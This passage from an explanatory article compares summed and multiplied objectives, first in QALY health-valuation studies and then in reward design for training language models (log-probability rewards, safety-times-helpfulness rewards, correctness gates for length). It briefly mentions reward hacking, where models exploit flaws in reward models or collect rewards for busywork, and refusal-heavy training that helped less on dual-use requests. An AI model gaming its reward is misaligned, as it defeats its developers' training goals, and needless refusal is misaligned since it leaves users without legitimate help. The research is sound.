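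A single negative factor can also make a product rank options wrongly. Suppose a company multiplies profit by a safety score between 0 and 1, and two factories each lose 2 million dollars. The safe one, scoring 0.9, gets −1.8 and the dangerous one, scoring 0.5, gets −1, so the dangerous factory ranks higher. The same arithmetic is right for ten years of severe pain, because people want less time in pain, but wrong for safety, which the company presumably wants whether or not it makes money. Replacing every negative profit with 0 prevents the reversal, but then all loss-making factories get the same product.

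### Gambles on health and length of life

Miyamoto and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that adding separate values for duration and quality doesn't suit health. One coin toss gives either 1 year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health. The other gives either 1 year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. A sum makes the two tosses equally good, but Miyamoto and colleagues expect people to prefer the first. If poor health has a quality of 0.3 and excellent health has a quality of 1, the first toss averages 12.65 QALYs and the second 4.25.

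Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, put similar choices to 121 students in Rotterdam. One question offered a coin toss between 40 years at 40% of full health and 20 years at 60%, or a coin toss between 20 years at 40% and 40 years at 60%. The product of years and health averages 14 QALYs for the first option and 16 for the second, so the second, which pairs the longer life with the better health, ranks higher. About 90% of the answers to three such questions favoured this pairing, and the researchers classified 96% of the students as correlation loving.

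Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2018), in *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain*, asked similar questions about length of life and wealth, and found correlation aversion for gains and correlation seeking for losses. The preference for joint success in the student experiment therefore seems to reflect how time and quality depend on each other, not a general taste for such gambles.

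The students' choices fit a product much better than a sum, but any formula with a positive interaction would predict them. With a pure product, people's attitude to risks in quality also can't depend on how long they will live. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon tested this by letting students choose the intensity of a treatment for someone at 60% of full health. At full intensity, the treatment was equally likely to raise quality to 100% or lower it to 50%, and lower intensities brought smaller changes. The average intensity was nearly constant, as a product predicts, at 64% with 20 years to live, 63% with 30 and 62% with 40. But only 41% of students gave the same answer when one of these questions came up again, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

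The students' answers fit the assumption of linear time less well. Another question asked them to choose between 30 years for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 40 years, always at 60% of full health. Both options average 18 QALYs, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. Students chose the less risky option in 74% of their answers to questions like this. The published version, *Multivariate risk preferences in the quality-adjusted life year model*, finds no definitive departure from the product but recommends that cost-effectiveness analyses allow for risk aversion.

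### Time limits and crossed-out symptoms

The students considered only states better than death. In very bad states, extra time can be good up to a point and bad after it, a different problem that researchers call maximal endurable time. Miyamoto and colleagues describe a patient who found his health almost intolerable but wanted to live at least five more years to see his son graduate from high school.

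No value of V can represent such a preference, because V would have to be positive for the patient to prefer a few years in the state to immediate death, and negative for the patient to prefer a few years to many. The zero-condition still holds, but standard gamble invariance fails, and so does generalised utility independence, because only some of the preferences over duration reverse.

This pattern may be common for severe states. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Australian adults in 2021 while they chose between lives of different quality and length. Almost half showed a maximal endurable time for very poor health, with turning points from 3 months to 2 years. The sample is too small to estimate how common the pattern is among the public, but the interviews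 show that some people have reasons for it rather than making errors.

The interviews also suggest why the zero of quality is hard to find. Most participants valued a final week or few weeks for saying goodbye and putting their affairs in order. Someone may therefore prefer three weeks in a terrible state to dying at once, even if they consider the state itself worse than death. An analyst who inferred the state's quality from this choice alone would give it a positive value.

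People may also fail to multiply when they answer a survey, whatever their real preferences are. When two options shared some symptoms, several of Peasgood's participants ignored those symptoms even though the durations differed. One said they "just put a line through it". This shortcut is safe in a sum, where the same term on both sides cancels, but not when quality is multiplied by durations that differ.

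| Life | QALYs if nobody has pain | QALYs if both lives include pain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, no mobility problems | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |
| 13 years with mobility problems | 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 | 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 |

The pain is equally severe in both lives, but it changes which one is better because the longer life contains three more years of it. Someone who ignores the pain because both lives have it will choose the longer life even when the shorter one has more QALYs.

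Jonker and Norman (2022) found larger-scale evidence of this in *Not all respondents use a multiplicative utility function in choice experiments*. According to Peasgood and colleagues, the data from two standard health questionnaires fitted best when the researchers assumed that most respondents had added health and duration. Correcting for this changed the range of the quality weights, so an analyst who wrongly assumes that respondents multiply can miscalculate a treatment's QALYs.

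These answers are weak evidence that people really value life additively, since a sum would violate the zero-condition. More likely, respondents are simplifying a difficult task. Jonker and Norman recommend a more constrained format for the questions. In one such design, people first choose between two health states that last equally long. They then compare one of those states with a shorter life in full health or with immediate death. Ignoring a symptom that both states share doesn't distort the first choice, because the durations are equal.

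## Training a language model to be helpful and harmless at once

Developers of language models also have to decide whether to add or multiply objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes answers to prompts, a separate reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If developers score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and add the scores, a high helpfulness score can make up for a low harmlessness score, because the scores have no upper limit.

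*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make a sum of scores act as a logical AND. The method converts each score into the probability that the answer is good in that respect, then adds the logarithms of the probabilities.

### From scores to probabilities

Reward models usually learn from people who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

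P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when A's score is 2 higher and 0.98 when it is 4 higher. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference answer for each prompt, and call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference could be a refusal such as "I can't answer that". If the reference has a score of r₀, an answer with a score of r is good with probability

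p = σ(r − r₀)

The logarithm comes from the way RLHF limits changes to the model. The algorithm maximises the average utility of the answers minus a penalty, which is a constant γ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting version. A known result is that the best model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(u/γ)

where u is the answer's utility. Wang and colleagues want a model that answers as the starting model would if someone threw away all its bad answers. By Bayes' rule, that model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times p. When γ is 1, the two formulas agree if e^u = p, so the utility has to be log p. Other values of γ raise p to the power 1/γ, which makes the preference for good answers stronger or weaker.

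The same argument works for two qualities, with the event "good in both respects" in place of "good". If the two judgements are independent, this event has probability p₁p₂, and its utility is

log(p₁p₂) = log p₁ + log p₂

Adding the logarithms therefore scores the event that the answer is both helpful and harmless. More qualities simply add more terms.

### Two answers compared

Suppose one answer is very helpful but probably harmful, and another is slightly more helpful and slightly less harmful than the reference. The table shows raw scores relative to the reference.

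| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on helpfulness | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Probability of being good on harmlessness | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Raw scores | 4.60 and −1.39 | 0.41 and 0.41 |
| Sum of raw scores | 3.21 | 0.81 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.198 | 0.36 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.62 | −1.02 |

The first answer has the higher sum of raw scores, but the second has the higher sum of logarithms. When γ is 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by 11, while training on the logarithms divides that ratio by about 1.8.

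Under the Bradley–Terry model, a raw score measured from the reference is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so adding raw scores is equivalent to multiplying odds. The first answer's odds are 99 and 0.25, with a product of 24.75, while the second's are 1.5 and 1.5, with a product of 2.25. The raw sum fails because odds can grow without limit, so a very large factor can make up for a small one. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the product of the first answer's probabilities can never exceed 0.2, however helpful the answer is.

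The same limit matters when training for a single quality. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that people would prefer to the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Few readers would notice the difference, yet training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the logarithms of the preference probabilities multiplies it by only 1.01.

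### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues used two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, one with about 44,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and the other with about 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on each dataset and used the models' scores to train a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They compared their method with a weighted sum of the raw scores, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best.

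An answer counted as a win if it was better than the starting model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model that was not used in training judged the answers, so the language model could not win simply by exploiting flaws in the small reward models (reward hacking).

The sum of logarithms won more often. It also did better in a second test, which involved no training. In that test, the researchers sampled up to 191 answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. They published the results as curves, not as a table of win rates.

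Models trained with the new method had an advantage over those trained with the raw sum even when they had moved only a little from the starting version. There is little reward hacking at that stage, so Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the logical AND. With more training, the raw sum led to reward hacking and the gap became much wider. The raw sum also tended to produce answers with one score much higher than the other, while the new method more often produced answers with similar scores.

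An answer passed the test only if it beat the median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the test was an AND. This suits a developer who requires both, but it gives little evidence about which method is better for someone who would accept some harm in exchange for more help.

The protection against reward hacking may depend on the setting. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the log-probability to a single reward with a different model, Gemma2-2B, and reward hacking still occurred. On one benchmark, the trained model won 47.6% of comparisons with its starting version, after a correction for answer length. It won 0.1% when trained on the raw score and 70.8% when trained on the probability itself. The experiment used only one reward, so it did not test the AND.

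### How far the sum of logarithms is an AND

The derivation assumes that the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent once the prompt and the answer are fixed, as Marom assumed for film genres. In the example, the ranking holds without this assumption. The first answer has a probability of at most 0.2 of being good on both counts, and the second has a probability of at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

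The product can misrank answers when their scores are closer. An answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.25, which beats 0.225 for an answer with 0.9 and 0.25. But if the first answer gives detailed medical advice, and the people who find the detail helpful are exactly those who find it harmful, then nobody considers the answer both helpful and harmless, and the second answer should rank higher.

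A weight on a logarithm acts as an exponent on the probability, as in the Human Development Index. If the weights differ, the sum is no longer the logarithm of the probability that both qualities are good. In the example, giving helpfulness a weight of 3 and harmlessness a weight of 1 ranks the harmful answer first.

Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for such weights and adjust the reference answers instead. Choosing a harmlessness reference that scores 2 points lower raises the first answer's probability of being harmless from 0.2 to about 0.65 and the second's from 0.6 to about 0.92. The products become 0.64 and 0.55, so the first answer now ranks higher. The same change would add 2 to both raw sums without changing their order. A developer who uses this method has to decide what score counts as good enough for each quality, and this choice can determine which answer ranks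 higher.

The AND applies to each answer separately, but training maximises an average over many answers, and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. Suppose half of model A's answers have a 0.9 probability of being helpful and a 0.9 probability of being harmless, and the other half have 0.1 for both. Each of model B's answers has 0.9 for one quality and 0.1 for the other.

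| Model | Average sum of logarithms | Share of answers good on both |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.41 | ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 41% |
| B | −2.41 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |

Model A gives a good answer more than four times as often as the other model, but the two have the same average score, just as the plain sum gave the earlier pair of gambles equal scores. Averaging the products would have given the models different scores.

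The derivation is correct. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the logarithm leads to the distribution of answers that Wang and colleagues asked for, but it does not maximise the share of answers that are both helpful and harmless.

The logarithm also puts more weight on a model's worst answers. Raising an answer's probability of being good from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to its score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12, although both changes increase the share of good answers equally. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it focuses training on the prompts the model handles badly.

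### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied the scores themselves when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward as

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the safety policy has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A borderline answer keeps part of its reward. A refusal can earn a high reward too, because h also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. Without this, a model faced with a dangerous request would have no good option, since a full answer would fail on safety and a refusal on helpfulness.

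Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They trained the first with the new method and taught the second to refuse dangerous requests. They then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The first model gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe on the other prompts. It was also more helpful.

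These results support the new training as a whole, but they don't show that a product is better than a sum. Neither version used a summed reward, and the new method also taught the model a wider range of responses before it started using the product.

### Correct answers and short answers

Researchers have compared sums with products and gates more directly when training models to solve math problems correctly and briefly. Many of them use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

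Nvidia's *GDPO* paper (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave one point for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. With the two rewards added together, a small model earned nearly all the length points within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy at first fell.

Lowering the weight on length did little to help. With a larger model, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

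Liu and colleagues then made correctness a gate for the length reward, so that a short answer earned its extra point only if it was right. If C and L are the indicators for correctness and length, the total reward changes from C + L to

C + CL = C(1 + L)

A short correct answer scores 2, a long correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. These scores come from the mixed form used for the film recommender, with 1 added inside the bracket.

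They tested the gate with GRPO and with their own algorithm, GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them. They standardise separately because GRPO can erase the difference between meeting one objective and meeting two. In a group of two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO turns the rewards into −0.71 and 0.71, and it does the same with 0 and 2. GDPO turns the second pair into −1.41 and 1.41. The table shows the AIME results for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

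| Training | Length reward | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate reliably gave correctness priority over length, but it didn't always make the model more accurate. With either algorithm, it raised accuracy on AIME but made the model's answers too long more often. With GDPO, it also raised accuracy on two of four other sets of problems, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on one. With GRPO, it lowered accuracy on three of those four sets and left it unchanged on the other.

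A gate of this kind needs a clear point at which an answer passes. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use a product that also works for graded rewards. They multiply the task reward R by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer:

R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α set to 0.33, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by shortening it.

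When Li and colleagues added a length term to the reward instead, the model quickly learned to write very short answers and its task reward fell, with every weight they tried. With the product, the task reward rose throughout training.

Training with the product gave higher scores and shorter answers than training that ignored length. On the 2024 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the product got 60.1% right with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens when trained on correctness alone. On a chat benchmark, where the reward was graded, another model scored 92.8 with the product and 90.6 without it, and its answers were half as long with the product.

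### When every answer passes the gate

A gate has no effect on the ranking once every answer in a group passes it. The secondary reward then determines which answers become more likely, even if its values differ only slightly. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how standardising each reward separately can exaggerate these small differences.

Suppose a group has eight correct answers, and one of them has a length reward 0.01 lower than the others. Standardising the length rewards gives that answer a score of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct and get the full length reward, while four are wrong and get no length reward. The standardised correctness and length rewards of each wrong answer add up to only −1.87. An answer that is slightly too long in the first group is therefore penalised more than a wrong answer in the second.

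Leng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. They used gated rewards for length and, on writing tasks, for quality. Dropping the gated rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3 points.

Their own method adjusts the standardised secondary scores within each group so that an answer with a higher main reward never gets a lower secondary score than one with a lower main reward. In the default version, all answers with the full main reward get the same secondary score, so length no longer affects how correct mathematics answers score against each other. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 54.3 with GDPO to 58.7, and two other models gained about five points each. However, the method controlled length less well, and correct mathematics answers earned lower length rewards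 at the end of training than at the start.

### When a zero stops the learning

A strict product can also fail when almost no answer meets all the requirements. Raising x by some amount raises the product xy by y times that amount, so if y is 0, improving x leaves the product at 0.

In group-based training, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns 0. The table shows how often rewards differ within a group of 16 answers if each answer meets each requirement with probability 0.1 and the requirements are independent.

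| Number of requirements | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 97% | 15% |
| 3 | 99% | 2% |

With three requirements, the product gives no guidance on 98% of the prompts. The model may be close to meeting each requirement, but the training signal rarely shows this. Adding another requirement to a product can therefore stop the training, even if the requirement is reasonable.

When two scores are multiplied, a zero in one removes any reward for improving the other. Whether this is a problem depends on what the other score measures. Li and colleagues want length to stop mattering when an answer is wrong, because a short wrong answer is no better than a long one. But a model learning to be both helpful and safe may need credit for becoming safer before it is able to help.

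The sum of logarithms avoids the stall, although it ranks individual answers in the same order as the product. Raising the probability of being helpful from 0.5 to 0.6 always adds 0.18 to the sum of logarithms. It adds 0.099 to the product when the probability of being harmless is 0.99, but only 0.001 when that probability is 0.01. The sigmoid never reaches 0, so the logarithm is always finite. However, training on the sum still rewards the model for making a harmful answer more helpful, which training on the product would barely do.

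A gate can be severe when a task has many steps. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) describes training AI agents to repair software over many steps. An agent that does not produce a repair gets no reward for any of its steps. This stops it from collecting rewards for busywork, but it also means that an agent that cannot yet finish a repair gets no credit for taking better steps.

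Other designs keep some reward outside the gate. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, uses the formula

0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75·C·S·(1 + 0.15A)

Here F is correct formatting, C is a correct final answer, S is how well the reasoning steps match a reference solution, and A is whether the last step agrees with the answer. A well-formatted wrong answer scores 0.10 even if every step matches. A well-formatted correct answer scores 0.35 if no steps match and about 1.21 if everything is right. The separate terms for formatting and correctness let the model learn both before its reasoning matches the reference, but if it never gets a problem right, it learns only the formatting.

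*SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead keeps each penalty factor above zero by setting it to 1 − λr, where λ is less than 1 and r is the share of reasoning steps with a particular fault, such as repetition. The mild penalty on lay-offs is the same kind of factor.

A developer can also change the formula during training. *FACES* (2026) does this for a model that gives emotional support, because a sum can let a good understanding of the user hide a poor response, while multiplying every score makes training too sensitive to noise. Training begins with the sum of a reward for correct formatting and a reward for the quality of the response, so the model can earn partial credit while it learns the basics. Later, the formula averages three scores for understanding the user and multiplies the average by gates for the choice of strategy and the quality of the response. A poor response then limits the reward,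 however well the model has understood the user.
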